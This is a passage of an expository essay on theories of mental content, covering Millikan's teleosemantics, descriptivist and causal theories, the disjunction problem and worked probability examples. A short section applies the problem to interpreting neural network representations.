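Millikan argued in 1998 that this problem also affects other theories of concepts. She considered five kinds of theory listed in a review by the psychologist Lloyd Komatsu, based on definitions, prototypes, exemplars, schemas and explanations. A schema is an organised outline with slots for information such as what a cat eats and where it sleeps. On an explanation-based theory, Joan's concept consists partly of beliefs about why the features go together, such as that cats have sharp claws because they hunt. The theories differ about what information people store, but Millikan thinks that on all five the stored information determines the concept's extension.

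She makes the same charge against psychologists who believe that nature divides animals into kinds. In her view, they treat the real kind as prompting a learner to form a category, but then let the learner decide what belongs in it. She quotes a 1992 paper by Ward and Becker that equates a category's extension with "the set of items that the learner considers to be members". This is evidence that at least some psychologists take a position on what determines membership, contrary to Machery's suggestion that prototype theorists are silent on it. But someone could drop the assumption that the learner determines membership and keep every correlation that Rosch and Mervis found.

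Several of the commentaries published with Millikan's paper defended the assumption. Gregory Murphy argued that psychologists use concepts to explain what people say and do, and that these explanations depend on stored information. If someone asks whether a ring is expensive and hears "It's solid gold!", the reply answers the question because both people know that gold costs a lot. He also doubted that the world contains enough boundaries for concepts to match. "Tree" and "fish" do not correspond to any recognised biological class, and a dog's concept of a door might include windows that it can climb through. Murphy thought that one has to work out the dog's own criteria to find out what its concept covers. James Hampton added the examples of "home town" and "favourite food", which apply to different things for different people, and of moral concepts, where he thought it would be extreme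 to insist that every dispute has an objective answer.

Millikan replied that her theory concerned only what she calls substances (individuals, stuffs and real kinds), and that she had never claimed that all concepts worked in the same way. This reply is consistent with her view of cats, but it allows that descriptivism could be true of concepts like "favourite food". Another commentator, Jürgen Schröder, objected that her theory could not explain why people find some members of a kind more typical than others. Millikan suggested that people build a stereotype from a kind's most stable properties and use it when they have to guess. On that account, Rosch and Mervis discovered something about how people identify things, which Millikan did not dispute.

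### The child who calls a lion "kitty"

Millikan questioned the linguist George Lakoff's view that children who call lions "kitty" have a wider category than adults. Some commentators on her paper thought he might be right. Michael Ghiselin, a biologist, said a zoologist would be delighted if her child called a tiger a kitty, because the child would have put it in the right family. Adults also use "cat" for lions and tigers. Jean Mandler, a psychologist, cited evidence that infants first form very broad concepts, such as animal, and that their nouns take many months to narrow to adult usage. If so, a child might begin with a wider category and apply it correctly.

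Millikan conceded part of this. She accepted that the child's word is equivocal between house cats and the cat family generally, because the child stores what she hears about kitties together with what she learns about lions at the zoo. The child has mixed two kinds of animal together and will have to separate them. She has not mastered a wider category, but she is not simply wrong about the lion either, so "kitty" is a weaker example of plain error than it first appeared. Joan's case is a better example, because Millikan counts a concept as equivocal only when no one kind was clearly the main source of the information in it, and eight of Joan's ten animals were cats.

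The philosopher Colin Allen asked Millikan what could show that a concept had stayed the same while its owner got better at using it. Infant vervet monkeys give the eagle alarm call when they see falling leaves, whereas adults give it only for the birds that hunt them. The infant may be misusing the adults' call, or the call may change its meaning as the infant grows up. Millikan answered that the call is an immature signal for predators if infants evolved through natural selection to develop predator calls. Her answer depends on the monkeys' history, so watching what an infant does now would not be enough to confirm it.

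### Ignorance and error

The philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam published the best-known arguments against descriptivism in the 1970s. Some of these arguments concern people who know too little about a thing to distinguish it from others. Many people can say only that Richard Feynman was a physicist, which is true of thousands of others, yet they refer to him when they use his name. Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, and what he knew about elms was also true of beeches, but his word "elm" still applied only to elms. In such cases, the stored information fits too many things to explain what the word refers to.

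Other arguments concern people whose information is wrong. Suppose a woman believes only that the logician Kurt Gödel proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, when in fact an unknown man called Schmidt proved it. Her description fits Schmidt, but Kripke argued that when she says "Gödel" she is talking about Gödel and has a false belief about him. Putnam similarly imagined discovering that all cats were robots. He thought we would have been badly wrong about cats, but would not conclude that there had never been any.

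These arguments work only if readers share the verdicts. In another commentary on Millikan's paper, Bradley Franks and Nick Braisby reported that Braisby and colleagues had studied how people use words in scenarios like Putnam's, and that their usage did not fit his view. They also raised an older difficulty, which is that someone can think about the morning star and the evening star without realising that both are the planet Venus. If a concept only refers to its object, the two thoughts should have the same content. A descriptivist can answer that the person has a different description for each. Millikan's distinction between concepts and conceptions allows a similar answer, because the person has two ways of identifying one planet. Millikan also says that she does not base her case on imagined scenarios like Putnam's, so Braisby's results count against Putnam more than against her.

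### Descriptivist replies and what they cost

A descriptivist could put the missing connection into the description. Perhaps Joan associates "cat" with "whatever kind of animal caused my use of this word". That would cover someone who knows nothing else about cats, and it gives the right result for the fox if cats were the main cause. But it requires every thinker to have thoughts about words and causes. Millikan points out that infants recognise their mothers and dogs recognise their masters, and neither is likely to have a theory of where its thoughts come from. It is also unclear which cause the description picks out, since two foxes, the light in Joan's eyes and whoever taught her the word all played a part. And if a causal connection is enough to single out cats, it could presumably do so even if Joan had never described it to herself.

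The record could also include a placeholder for an essence, some hidden nature that makes an animal a cat. Joan's description would then be "whatever has the same inner nature as most of these animals", and she need not know what that nature is. Psychologists have found that people often reason as though kinds had such essences. Alison Gopnik, commenting on Millikan, argued that this habit is enough to explain the intuitions behind Kripke's and Putnam's examples. She suggested that we may be built to think of concepts as depending on the outside world, even if the best scientific account of them mentions only what is in the head.

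This is probably the most attractive reply, because it makes Joan wrong about the fox even in daylight. But it gives up the idea that her settled way of sorting animals determines which ones count as cats. Her record now only identifies a sample of animals, and biology determines what else belongs with them. If half her sample were foxes, the description would not pick out either kind. There may also be no essence for the description to pick out. Millikan holds that members of a species are alike largely because they descend from one another, not because they share an inner nature, and chairs have no hidden nature. A descriptivist could use the description "whatever explains why these are alike" instead, but Joan would then need an even more sophisticated thought to think about cats.

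The third reply is deference. Putnam's "elm" might mean "whatever the experts call elms", and Joan's "cat" might mean whatever zoologists call cats. This works well for words that people pick up from others. But the experts cannot all mean "whatever the experts call elms", so someone's concept must get its extension in another way. Deference also doesn't help with animals, infants or people who lived with cats before there were zoologists. In his commentary on Millikan's paper, Frank Keil argued that deference takes some knowledge. To rely on chemists about gold, a person needs a rough idea of what chemists do and what they can tell apart. He imagined someone who hears of "pyrosomes" and misunderstands so badly that he can't say whether they are sea animals, vitamins or musical instruments. Keil thought this person could refer to pyrosomes but doubted that he had a concept of them.

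A theory that explains a concept's content entirely through descriptions must also explain the content of those descriptions. Joan's record mentions fur and thin tails, and she can misjudge a tail as easily as she can misjudge a cat. If "thin tail" applies to whatever she would accept as a thin tail, the difficulty about the fox arises again for features. Millikan considers the standard answer, that people recognise properties correctly in normal conditions. But the normal conditions for seeing a mountain's shape differ from those for seeing a flea's, and it would be circular to define them as the conditions in which people get the shape right. She argues that if someone did find a definition that wasn't circular, it ought to work just as well for recognising cats, without a description of their tails.

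## Why correlation alone leaves no room for error

If no description in Joan's head settles which animals her concept covers, perhaps causes do. When she thinks that a cat is there, a cat has usually caused the thought, whatever she believes about cats. Causal theories of content begin from this fact. They apply easily to infants and dogs, because cats can cause a thought in a thinker who has no definition, no expert to rely on and no idea of a hidden essence. Their main difficulty is explaining mistakes.

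### The disjunction problem

The simplest of these theories is the crude causal theory, which Jerry Fodor criticised in 1987. On this theory, a state represents that a certain kind of thing is present if and only if, every time the state occurs, a thing of that kind causes it. Suppose a small fox at dusk makes Joan think that a cat is there.

1. Cats caused the state on earlier occasions, and tonight a small fox caused it.
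2. So cats do not cause the state every time it occurs.
3. According to the theory, the state therefore does not represent that a cat is there.
4. Something that is either a cat or a small fox has caused it every time, so it represents that a cat or a small fox is there.
5. A small fox is there, so Joan's thought is true.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that any possible error stops counting as one as soon as it happens. If a rabbit sets off the state tomorrow, the content becomes "a cat, a small fox or a rabbit is there", and Joan is right again. This is called the disjunction problem because the theory gives states contents joined by "or" when they should have simpler ones.

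The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* lists unwanted causes other than look-alikes, including a dose of LSD, electrodes in the brain, and the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?", which can make someone think of a dog when none is near. Even when a real cat causes Joan's thought, the pattern of light on her retina causes it too. A causal theory has to pick out the cat from all these causes without appealing to what the thought means, since that meaning is what the theory is meant to explain.

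### Measuring the correlation

Fodor argued in 1984 that a theory still leaves no room for error if it requires only a strong correlation, not one that holds every time. The weaker requirement is meant to let a mental state represent cats even though a fox sometimes triggers it. But the state correlates even better with "cat or fox" than with "cat", so the theory would give it that content, and applying it to a fox would be correct.

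Suppose Joan has 1,000 encounters with animals. Her state occurs, or fires, for all 90 cats and all 10 small foxes at dusk, and for nothing else. A standard measure of how closely two things go together is mutual information. It is the average amount, in bits, that one learns about whether a cat is present by finding out whether the state has fired:

I = Σ p(r, c) × log₂ [p(r, c) / (p(r) × p(c))]

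Here r is whether the state fires and c is whether a cat is present. The sum covers the four combinations of r and c. The fraction compares how often each combination occurs with how often it would occur if r and c were independent.

| Combination | "Cat" | "Cat or small fox at dusk" |
|---|---|---|
| State fires, animal fits | 0.09 × log₂(0.09/0.009) = 0.2990 | 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.01) = 0.3322 |
| State fires, animal does not fit | 0.01 × log₂(0.01/0.091) = −0.0319 | 0 |
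| State silent, animal fits | 0 | 0 |
| State silent, animal does not fit | 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.819) = 0.1225 | 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.81) = 0.1368 |
| **Total** | **0.3896** | **0.4690** |

The state carries about 0.390 bits about "cat" and 0.469 bits about "cat or small fox at dusk". The second figure is the highest possible for any content, because it equals the total uncertainty about whether the state will fire. If a state represents whatever it correlates with best, then this one represents "cat or small fox at dusk", and all ten of Joan's thoughts about foxes are true. More encounters in the same proportions would give the same result.

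The words "at dusk" matter here. Suppose that 40 of the other 900 animals were small foxes in daylight, which Joan recognised as foxes.

| Possible content | Encounters that fit it | Chance that the state fires if the content holds | Chance that the content holds if the state fires | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cat | 90 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.390 |
| A cat or a small fox at dusk | 100 | 1 | 1 | 0.469 |
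| A cat or a small fox | 140 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.348 |

"Cat" scores higher than "cat or small fox", and only the disjunction that includes "at dusk" scores higher than "cat". So Fodor's claim depends on which disjunctions are allowed and how correlation is measured. In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober explain that Fodor is right if correlation means the probability that the content holds when the state fires, since "X or Y" is never less probable than X. Other measures can favour X. In one of their examples, a state raises the probability of X from 0.175 to 0.392 but lowers the probability of "X or Y" from 0.824 to 0.608.

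Under a weaker rule, a state represents whatever it is positively correlated with. Sober, Shapiro and Roche (2018), in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, point out that this rule obviously allows misrepresentation. When Joan's state fires, the probability of a cat rises from 0.09 to 0.9, so the state can fire mistakenly when no cat is there. But the probability of a small fox at dusk also rises, from 0.01 to 0.1. By the same rule, her state represents that a small fox is there at dusk, and that representation is false whenever she sees a cat.

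### Ideal conditions and a period of learning

A natural way to repair the theory is to count only the causes that operate in ideal conditions, such as good light and a clear view. If Joan never takes a fox for a cat in good light, foxes are not part of the content of her cat thoughts, and the one a fox causes at dusk is false. The restriction also excludes LSD and electrodes from the content.

But even in good light, a cat casts an image on Joan's retina, and a question can make her think of cats. Fodor also asked why the content in good light should carry over to the dark. Even if the state means "cat" by day, one could claim that it means "cat or small fox" at dusk, which would make Joan right both times. The theory needs a reason to treat daylight as the standard for dusk, other than that Joan gets cats right in daylight. And if she has learned to count small foxes as cats, she does so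 even in perfect light, where this repair would make her correct.

Fred Dretske's 1981 proposal relied on a period of learning. While Joan is learning, a teacher makes sure that cats set off the state and other animals do not. After training, anything other than a cat that sets it off produces a false thought.

Fodor objected that nobody stops learning at a definite moment. He also asked what would have happened if a fox had turned up earlier. Suppose Joan's training ends on Friday and she sees the fox at dusk on Saturday. If it had come on Thursday, it would have set off the same state. So by Friday she had learned to respond to cats and to small foxes at dusk, although no fox had appeared during training. If we say she learned about cats because her teacher meant her to, we explain the content of her state by the content of the teacher's intentions, which the theory would also have to explain.

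### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution compares the causal connections with each other. Foxes set off Joan's state only because cats do. If cats stopped setting it off, foxes would stop too, but if foxes stopped, cats would carry on. On this theory, the state means "cat" if three conditions hold:

- It is a law that cats cause the state.
- If anything else causes the state, it does so only because cats do, and the reverse is not true.
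- This dependence holds now, and is not just a fact about how the connections arose.

The third condition rules out cases like Pavlov's dogs. The bell made them salivate only because food already did, but that dependence lies in the dogs' past, so it does not make salivating mean "food".

On this theory, Joan is mistaken at dusk, as we would ordinarily say, because better eyesight would break the connection between foxes and her state without affecting the one between cats and her state. But Adams and Aizawa argued in 1994 that an electrode acting directly on the neurons could set off the state whether or not cats did. The second condition would then fail for almost every state in the brain. The theory also has trouble with things that people cannot tell apart, such as the minerals jadeite and nephrite before chemists could distinguish them. Anyone who stopped responding to one would have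 stopped responding to the other, so each connection depended on the other and, on this theory, a thought about jade could not mean either mineral. The same problem would arise if Joan could not tell small foxes from cats in any light.

Several critics have also asked why the dependence should hold at all. If it holds because Joan mistakes foxes for cats, then her state already means "cat", and the dependence results from that meaning rather than explaining it. Resemblance cannot explain the dependence either, because cats and small foxes resemble each other equally, while the dependence runs in only one direction.

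### Statistical accounts of error

Marius Usher tried to explain error with probabilities alone. In *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001), he argued that a concept represents the class of things most likely to have caused it, which may not include whatever did cause it this time. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, write his account as two conditions. A state R represents a thing S if:

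- P(R | S) is greater than P(R | any other thing)
- P(S | R) is greater than P(S | any other state)

The first condition compares the things that set off a state. In the example with daylight foxes, a cat sets off Joan's state every time and a small fox does so in 10 of 50 cases, so the rates are 1 and 0.2. The second condition compares states and rules out more general ones, such as a state that fires for all mammals. Joan's state therefore represents cats, and she is wrong about the ten foxes.

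Usher's account even allows a state to be wrong most of the time. If an animal's alarm state fires for all 10 predators it meets and for 100 of 900 harmless noises, ten out of eleven alarms are false. On Usher's account the state still represents predators, because the probability that it fires is 1 given a predator and only about 0.11 given a harmless noise.

In *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, Usher (2004) concludes that a theory of content does not need functions. He regards mistakes as a normal result of sorting things with a noisy brain, not as malfunctions. He cites experiments by Freedman and colleagues in which monkeys learned to sort pictures of cats and dogs and then had to sort them by other features. Some brain cells that had responded to cats came to respond to animals with long legs. Usher thinks that these cells now represent long legs, whatever they represented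 before. A defender of functions could say that the new training gave the cells a new function, though Usher would take this as conceding that what a cell now responds to determines its content.

However, "cat or small fox at dusk" also scores 1 on the first condition, so Usher's account gives the right answer only if something excludes that candidate. The account also needs to exclude candidates with other qualifiers, such as "cat in daylight". Suppose Joan recognised all 60 cats she met in daylight but only 21 of the 30 she met at dusk. "Cat" now scores 0.9 and "cat in daylight" scores 1. If the state meant "cat in daylight", her 21 correct identifications of cats at dusk would count as mistakes.

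To exclude such candidates, Eliasmith (2005) proposes in *Neurosemantics and Categories* that a state refers to the causes on which it statistically depends most across all stimulus conditions, such as different distances and levels of light. On this account, the state is in error when it depends most on something else in a particular condition. Joan's state depends most on cats across all conditions, so it is mistaken at dusk, when it depends most on the fox in the garden.

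Eliasmith gives the example of mistaking a cat for a dog. He asks whether his "dog" state might refer to "dogs or this cat", and answers that in most conditions this cat would set off his "cat" state instead. Joan's figures support this answer, because including foxes in every light lowers the mutual information from 0.390 to 0.348. Eliasmith rejects "dogs or this cat under these conditions" because it specifies a condition, so nobody could measure how the state depends on that referent across all conditions.

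This works if we can clearly separate a thing from the conditions in which someone encounters it. Eliasmith suggests taking the conditions from other sciences, but he admits that changes in them can be hard to separate from changes in the thing. People can also think about shadows and sunsets, which consist partly of conditions of light. So a rule that excludes light from content cannot apply to every mental state, and the statistics do not show that it applies to Joan's.

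Eliasmith also thinks representations are better or worse, not simply right or wrong. Someone who remembers a black dog will get its exact shade wrong if pressed, but it seems harsh to call the whole memory a mistake. Treating accuracy as a matter of degree is reasonable for shades of black, but when Joan confused a fox with a cat, her error was more than a slight inaccuracy.

Robert Rupert's 1999 theory rules out contents like "cat or small fox at dusk" by considering only natural kinds. On his theory, a mental state represents the kind whose members trigger it at the highest rate. But the question "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?" may make a child think of pigs more reliably than pigs do, and sentences may count as a natural kind. If so, the theory implies that her concept of a pig refers to the question.

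Artiga and Sebastián accept that such accounts allow for occasional mistakes and some regular ones. Their counterexample is the dronefly, a harmless insect that deters predators because it looks like a honeybee. If droneflies come to set off a predator's state more reliably than bees do, the state represents droneflies on Usher's account. But droneflies are good to eat, so it is then hard to explain why the predator avoids them. Its behaviour makes sense if the state means something like "bee" or "dangerous animal". Joan's case is similar if she counts small foxes as cats in every light. Foxes then set off her state as reliably as cats do, or more reliably if a few odd-looking cats fail to set it off.

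Joan's state also depends more closely on the pattern of light reaching her eye than on the cat, because some cats fail to produce the right pattern. On Usher's first condition, the pattern would be the content of her state. Eliasmith excludes causes within the nervous system, but the light is outside it, so his rule does not exclude the light. Roche and Sober call this the distality problem. They examined eight theories that use only probabilities, and 240 combinations of them. Some could favour X over "X or Y", and some could favour a distant cause over a nearer one, but none could do both. They also found an odd measure, based on squared probabilities, that passes both tests but fails a stricter version of the disjunction problem. They conclude that the approach is in difficulty but that abandoning it would be premature.

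### Predictions that fail

*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* is a dialogue about the same problem in artificial neural networks. Some researchers try to infer what the activity inside a network represents from what it correlates with. Suppose a pattern of activity occurs when an image contains a horse, but also when it contains a cow at night. The network may have mistaken the cow for a horse, or the pattern may mean "horse or cow at night". The speakers argue that a researcher who relies on correlation cannot tell which is true, and may take an error for a second meaning.

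One reader replied that the answer depends on what the network predicts next. If the network confidently predicts that a torch would reveal a horse, it is wrong if the torch reveals a cow. If it predicts a 50 per cent chance of brown fur and a 50 per cent chance of black and white spots, the pattern may mean "horse or cow at night".

This test has the advantage of using a state's effects as well as its causes. Joan opened the door expecting the animal to come in, and it bolted. If she had thought it equally likely to bolt, there would be less reason to say that she took it for a cat. But the disjunction problem returns for predictions, because they are mental states too. Joan's expectation was mistaken if its content was that the animal would come in, but correct if its content was that the animal would come in or bolt.

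Failed predictions and mistakes can also occur separately. If a cat had bolted too, Joan would have made a bad prediction about an animal she had correctly identified. Conversely, a child who believes in Santa Claus expects presents on Christmas morning and gets them. The dialogue uses Santa to show that people can think about things that do not exist and therefore correlate with nothing. Another reader suggested that such thoughts are about a cultural idea, since someone who believed that Santa was green and hated fun would make bad predictions about what other people say. The child makes good predictions about what people say, but she is still wrong to think that Santa is coming.

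### From indication to the function of indicating

Dretske's later theory keeps the correlation but adds a function. He starts with indication. A state indicates a condition if the condition holds and, given certain background circumstances, the probability that the condition holds when the state occurs is 1. A child's spots can indicate measles, for example, but if she does not have measles, they do not indicate it at all, so they cannot indicate it falsely. Joan's state does not indicate cats, because the probability of a cat when it fires is only 0.9. In her 1,000 encounters, it indicates a cat or a small fox at dusk.

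In 1986 Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. A state can fail to perform its function, so this account leaves room for error. For example, a column of mercury can respond to both temperature and air pressure. If its function is to indicate temperature, a rise caused by pressure gives a false reading, but the same rise would be correct in a pressure gauge. Likewise, if the function of Joan's state is to indicate cats, it misrepresents the fox, even though the correlations have not changed.

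Dretske illustrated a difficulty with this proposal using marine bacteria that need to avoid oxygen. They contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, which leads them down into sediment with little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to their deaths instead. If the function of their magnets is to indicate where there is no oxygen, the bacteria have misrepresented their surroundings. But if the function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they have made no mistake, because the bar magnet has changed the field. The history of the bacteria fits both descriptions, because their ancestors survived by following the field away from oxygen.

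Even if the bacteria had a second sense and could also find the sediment by its dim light, the function might be to indicate "magnetic north or dim light". Dretske answered that a creature must be able to learn any number of new ways to detect the same thing. Joan can learn to recognise a cat by its miaow, its paw prints or the sound of the cat flap. He argued that because there is no fixed list of such signals, her state must have the function of indicating the cat rather than the signals.

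Philosophers disagree about whether Dretske's requirement works. It seems to imply that a creature's perceptions cannot be mistaken if it is born with them and cannot learn new ways of having them, and Dretske later appears to have dropped it as a general requirement. It also doesn't settle whether the bacteria's state is about magnetic north or oxygen-free water. To choose between them, a theory must explain why one is the function and the other is only the means of performing it. Millikan tries to do this by looking at how an organism uses the state.

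## Millikan's account: content from biological function

Whether Dretske's bacteria misrepresent their surroundings depends on what the magnets inside them are for. Millikan bases her theory of content on a general account of what things are for, which covers organs such as the heart, signals between animals, and beliefs and desires.

### What a heart is for

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why there are hearts today. Animals whose hearts pumped well tended to survive and have offspring with similar hearts, and the noise made no such difference. Millikan therefore calls pumping blood the heart's proper function.

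*In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan 1989) gives a rough definition: a thing has a proper function if it is a copy of earlier things that did something useful, and it exists partly because they did it. Millikan offers this as a theory of what functions are, much as H₂O is a theory of what water is, not of what people mean by the word. William Harvey's discovery of the heart's function without knowing about natural selection is therefore no objection to her definition.

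Millikan's definition allows for malfunction. A heart too diseased to pump still has the function of pumping, because it is a copy of hearts that pumped. Robert Cummins proposed in 1975 that a part's function is what it contributes to the workings of a larger system. The diseased heart contributes nothing, so on his proposal pumping is not its function and it isn't failing at anything. Defining function by what the heart is now disposed to do has the same limitation, because the diseased heart is not disposed to pump.

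Millikan thinks a diseased heart's resemblance to other hearts is not enough to classify it with them, and neither is the fact that typical hearts pump. A piece of driftwood may look exactly like an oar without being one, and most mating displays may fail to attract a mate, although attracting mates is what they are for. She accepts that Cummins describes a real kind of function, since clouds do function as rain-makers in the water cycle. But clouds are not for making rain, so a cloud that never produces any is not defective.

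A thing can also fail to perform its function without being defective. A healthy heart stops if it is deprived of oxygen, and Joan's eyes may be healthy when she mistakes a fox for a cat at dusk. Usher's point that mistakes are not malfunctions is therefore compatible with Millikan's theory, which holds that a mistake requires something to have failed to perform its function, but not to have been defective.

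### Normal conditions

Millikan uses "Normal conditions", with a capital N, for the circumstances that explain how things of a certain type performed their function in the past. Kingsbury, in *A Proper Understanding of Millikan*, uses the heart as an example. To find the Normal conditions for pumping blood, one looks for the least detailed explanation that shows, without gaps, how hearts have pumped blood. The explanation has to include the structure of the heart, the blood vessels leading to and from it, and the electrical impulses that make it beat, but it need not include the source of those impulses.

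Normal conditions may be rare. People blink whenever something moves too close to an eye, and Millikan (1995) points out in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that many of these blinks may be useless for each one that keeps something out. People have the reflex because of the few useful blinks, so conditions are Normal for it only when something is about to enter the eye.

Average conditions would be a poor definition of "normal" conditions. If someone sent every mouse but one into outer space, the average mouse would be in a vacuum, but the remaining mouse's habit of running from cats would still have the same purpose. "Normal" also can't mean the conditions in which a thing works properly, because the theory is meant to explain what working properly is.

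### From function to content

Millikan's theory of content combines these ideas as follows:

1. A producer makes a representation and a consumer responds to it. Natural selection or learning has shaped the two to work together.
2. The consumer has a proper function, which is whatever earlier consumers achieved that explains why there are consumers of this type now.
3. When earlier consumers achieved this in the Normal way, the representations they used corresponded to conditions in the world according to some rule.
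4. This mapping rule pairs every representation that the producer can make with a possible state of affairs.
5. A representation's content is the state of affairs that the rule pairs it with.

The producer and consumer may be two animals or two parts of one animal. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has questioned whether brains always contain two such parts. Research on the maps that rats form of their surroundings suggests there may be no separate mechanism that reads them. According to *Millikan and Her Critics* (Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford, 2013), Millikan accepts this and replies that a producer and consumer can share components and even operate at the same time.

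Her three best-known examples are the beaver, the honeybee and the frog.

| | Beaver | Honeybee | Frog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producer | A beaver that slaps its tail on the water | A bee that has found nectar | The frog's visual system |
| Representation | A splash | A dance | A signal in the brain |
| Consumer | Other beavers nearby | Bees watching the dance | The system that shoots out the tongue |
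| Consumer's function | To escape danger | To reach nectar | To get food |
| Content | Danger at this place and time | Nectar in a certain direction and at a certain distance | Food at this place and time |

### The beaver's splash

Beavers dive for cover when they hear another beaver slap the water. Diving helped their ancestors escape when danger was nearby and otherwise wasted energy. A Normal explanation of how those ancestors escaped therefore has to include the danger.

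The beaver's splash is a structured representation, because its time and place are part of it. A splash at the north end of a pond at six o'clock means that there is danger at the north end at six o'clock. If the beaver makes the same splash at the south end an hour later, it means that there is danger at the south end at seven. The same rule applies to ponds and times at which no beaver has ever splashed.

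A splash can have this content even if most splashes are false. Suppose that a colony hears 20 splashes, one set off by a wolf and 19 by branches falling harmlessly into the water. Each dive uses 1 unit of energy, and diving from the wolf is worth 100 units. A beaver that dives every time uses 20 units and gains 100, so it does better than one that ignores every splash. With these figures, diving is worthwhile as long as more than one splash in a hundred is true. In a review of Millikan's *Varieties of Meaning*, Shea similarly argues that failing to avoid a predator is so harmful that it is worth acting on signs that merely indicate a predator is more likely.

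A theory based on the best correlation would have trouble counting any of the splashes as mistakes, because a wolf or a falling branch was present all 20 times. But only the wolf explains how diving helped, since a beaver gains nothing by diving from a harmless branch. The content is therefore danger, and the other 19 splashes were mistakes. Mann and Pain likewise distinguish covariance, a natural relation in which two things tend to occur together, from a mapping relation that functions define.

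Usher's account also allows a state to be wrong most of the time, but unlike Millikan's, it requires the thing represented to set off the state more reliably than anything else does. On Millikan's account, a beaver's splash would still mean danger even if branches made beavers splash every time and wolves only half the time, provided that the splash had saved enough beavers to explain why they still dive in response.

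### The bee's dance

A honeybee that has found nectar returns to the hive and performs a waggle dance, in which she repeatedly runs in a straight line while shaking her body. The angle between this line and straight up corresponds to the angle between the sun and the nectar, and a longer run corresponds to a greater distance. Suppose that in one hive each second of waggling corresponds to 1,000 metres. The mapping rule is then:

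direction of nectar = direction of sun + angle of run

distance of nectar = 1,000 metres × length of run in seconds

If the sun is due south, at 180 degrees on a compass, and a bee waggles for 1.5 seconds at 40 degrees clockwise from straight up, the content of her dance is that there is nectar 1,500 metres away at 220 degrees. If the nectar is really at 200 degrees, the dance is false, and bees that follow it will arrive about 520 metres from the flowers.

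Changing the dance changes its content in a regular way. Another half second of waggling adds 500 metres to the indicated distance, and turning the run by 10 degrees turns the indicated direction by 10 degrees. A run of 1.37 seconds at 63 degrees would mean that there is nectar 1,370 metres away at 243 degrees, even if no bee had ever performed that exact dance.

Many other rules would pair dances with places just as well. A mirror-image rule would subtract the angle of the run instead of adding it, and would put the nectar in the first example at 140 degrees. Millikan rejects such rules because they do not explain how earlier bees found nectar. Ryder and colleagues describe an objection from Shea, who argues that a one-to-one match between representations and the world is too easy to find to serve Millikan's purpose. In this example, the history of successful flights selects one match from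 the many available.

### The frog's signal

A frog shoots out its tongue when something small and dark moves past. The tongue-shooting system exists because it fed earlier frogs when the visual signal that triggers the tongue corresponded to food. On Millikan's account, the signal therefore means that there is frog food at that place and time. If someone flicks a small dark pellet past the frog, the signal is false, even though nothing is wrong with the frog's eyes or brain.

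This reading also explains why the signal represents food rather than a cause that lies between the food and the signal. The signal correlates closely with a pattern of light on the frog's retina, but only the food nourishes the frog. Millikan's theory can treat Dretske's bacteria in the same way. Swimming towards magnetic north helped their ancestors only when it led away from oxygen, so their state means that there is oxygen-free water in that direction. The state is false when a bar magnet leads them upwards, towards oxygen.

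On Millikan's account, what the frog's signal means depends on what its consumer needs. Some philosophers think instead that it means only that something small, dark and moving is there, since that is all the frog can detect. A chapter called *Teleosemantics* applies Millikan's reasoning to adult vervet monkeys, which run into trees on hearing one alarm call, look up on hearing another and look down on hearing a third. The calls represent leopards, eagles and snakes respectively, because those are the predators that the responses suit.

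### New thoughts

Natural selection cannot have favoured a belief that nobody has had before, so Millikan's definition of proper function has a second part. If a mechanism's function is to achieve something by making things of a certain kind, the things it makes inherit that function. She calls these inherited functions derived proper functions.

Millikan's example is the chameleon, whose skin contains a mechanism that changes its colours to match whatever it is sitting on. Suppose a chameleon sits on an unusual pattern of green and brown blotches, and its skin takes on a pattern that no chameleon has ever had. The new pattern has the function of hiding the animal from predators, because that is what the mechanism is for. It performs this function in the Normal way only if it matches the surface. Kingsbury imagines a kind person moving a bright green chameleon from a brown log onto the grass,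 where it is well hidden, but only by accident.

Beliefs work similarly on this account. The mechanisms that form them have the function of producing beliefs that help to fulfil desires and lead to further true beliefs. Suppose that Joan wants to let her cat in, believes that it is at the back door, and opens the door. Her belief helps to fulfil her desire in the Normal way only if the cat is there. So the cat's presence is both a Normal condition for the belief to perform its function and the belief's correctness condition.

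A false belief can fulfil a desire by accident. Someone may take an umbrella because she wrongly believes it will rain, and stay dry when a water pipe bursts. Her belief was useful, but not in the way that explains why people have mechanisms for forming beliefs.

Learning can also establish functions. If Joan goes to the door whenever she hears a miaow because doing so has let the cat in before, her habit has the function of letting the cat in, which it acquired during her lifetime. Millikan extends the point to words, which people copy from one another because using them has had the right effects often enough.

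Millikan needs a mapping rule to explain why a new belief has one content rather than another. Kingsbury imagines being the first person to believe that play-dough is stuck to her computer mouse. Her belief is related to other beliefs about play-dough, computer mice and things being stuck together, and these relations correspond to relations among the states of affairs the beliefs are about. Replacing one concept in a belief changes the state of affairs it maps onto, just as turning a bee's dance changes the direction it indicates for the nectar. The rule assumes that each concept already has an extension, so Millikan must also explain how Joan's concept came to apply to cats. She bases this explanation on how concepts help people keep track of things.

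Jerry Fodor suspected that Millikan's theory was circular. Millikan explains the content of beliefs through the fulfilment of desires, and says the function of a desire is to bring about whatever would fulfil it. But one seems to need the content of a desire to know what would fulfil it. Kingsbury replies that the function is to bring about a certain state of affairs, whether or not anyone describes it as the object of the desire. People use the content of a desire to find out its function because they have no record of the relevant history. This answers the charge of circularity, but it also means the theory rarely gives an independent check in practice on what someone wants.

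### False beliefs that do some good

On Millikan's account, beliefs that helped people because they were false can still have the right content, even though content depends on past success. Kingsbury considers women who remember childbirth as less painful than it was. The false belief may make them more willing to have another child, so natural selection could have favoured a tendency to form it. But the belief would have this effect however painful childbirth was, so the pain is not a Normal condition for it. The belief gets its content from the rule for the whole system of beliefs, including those about childbirth and pain, and it is false by that rule.

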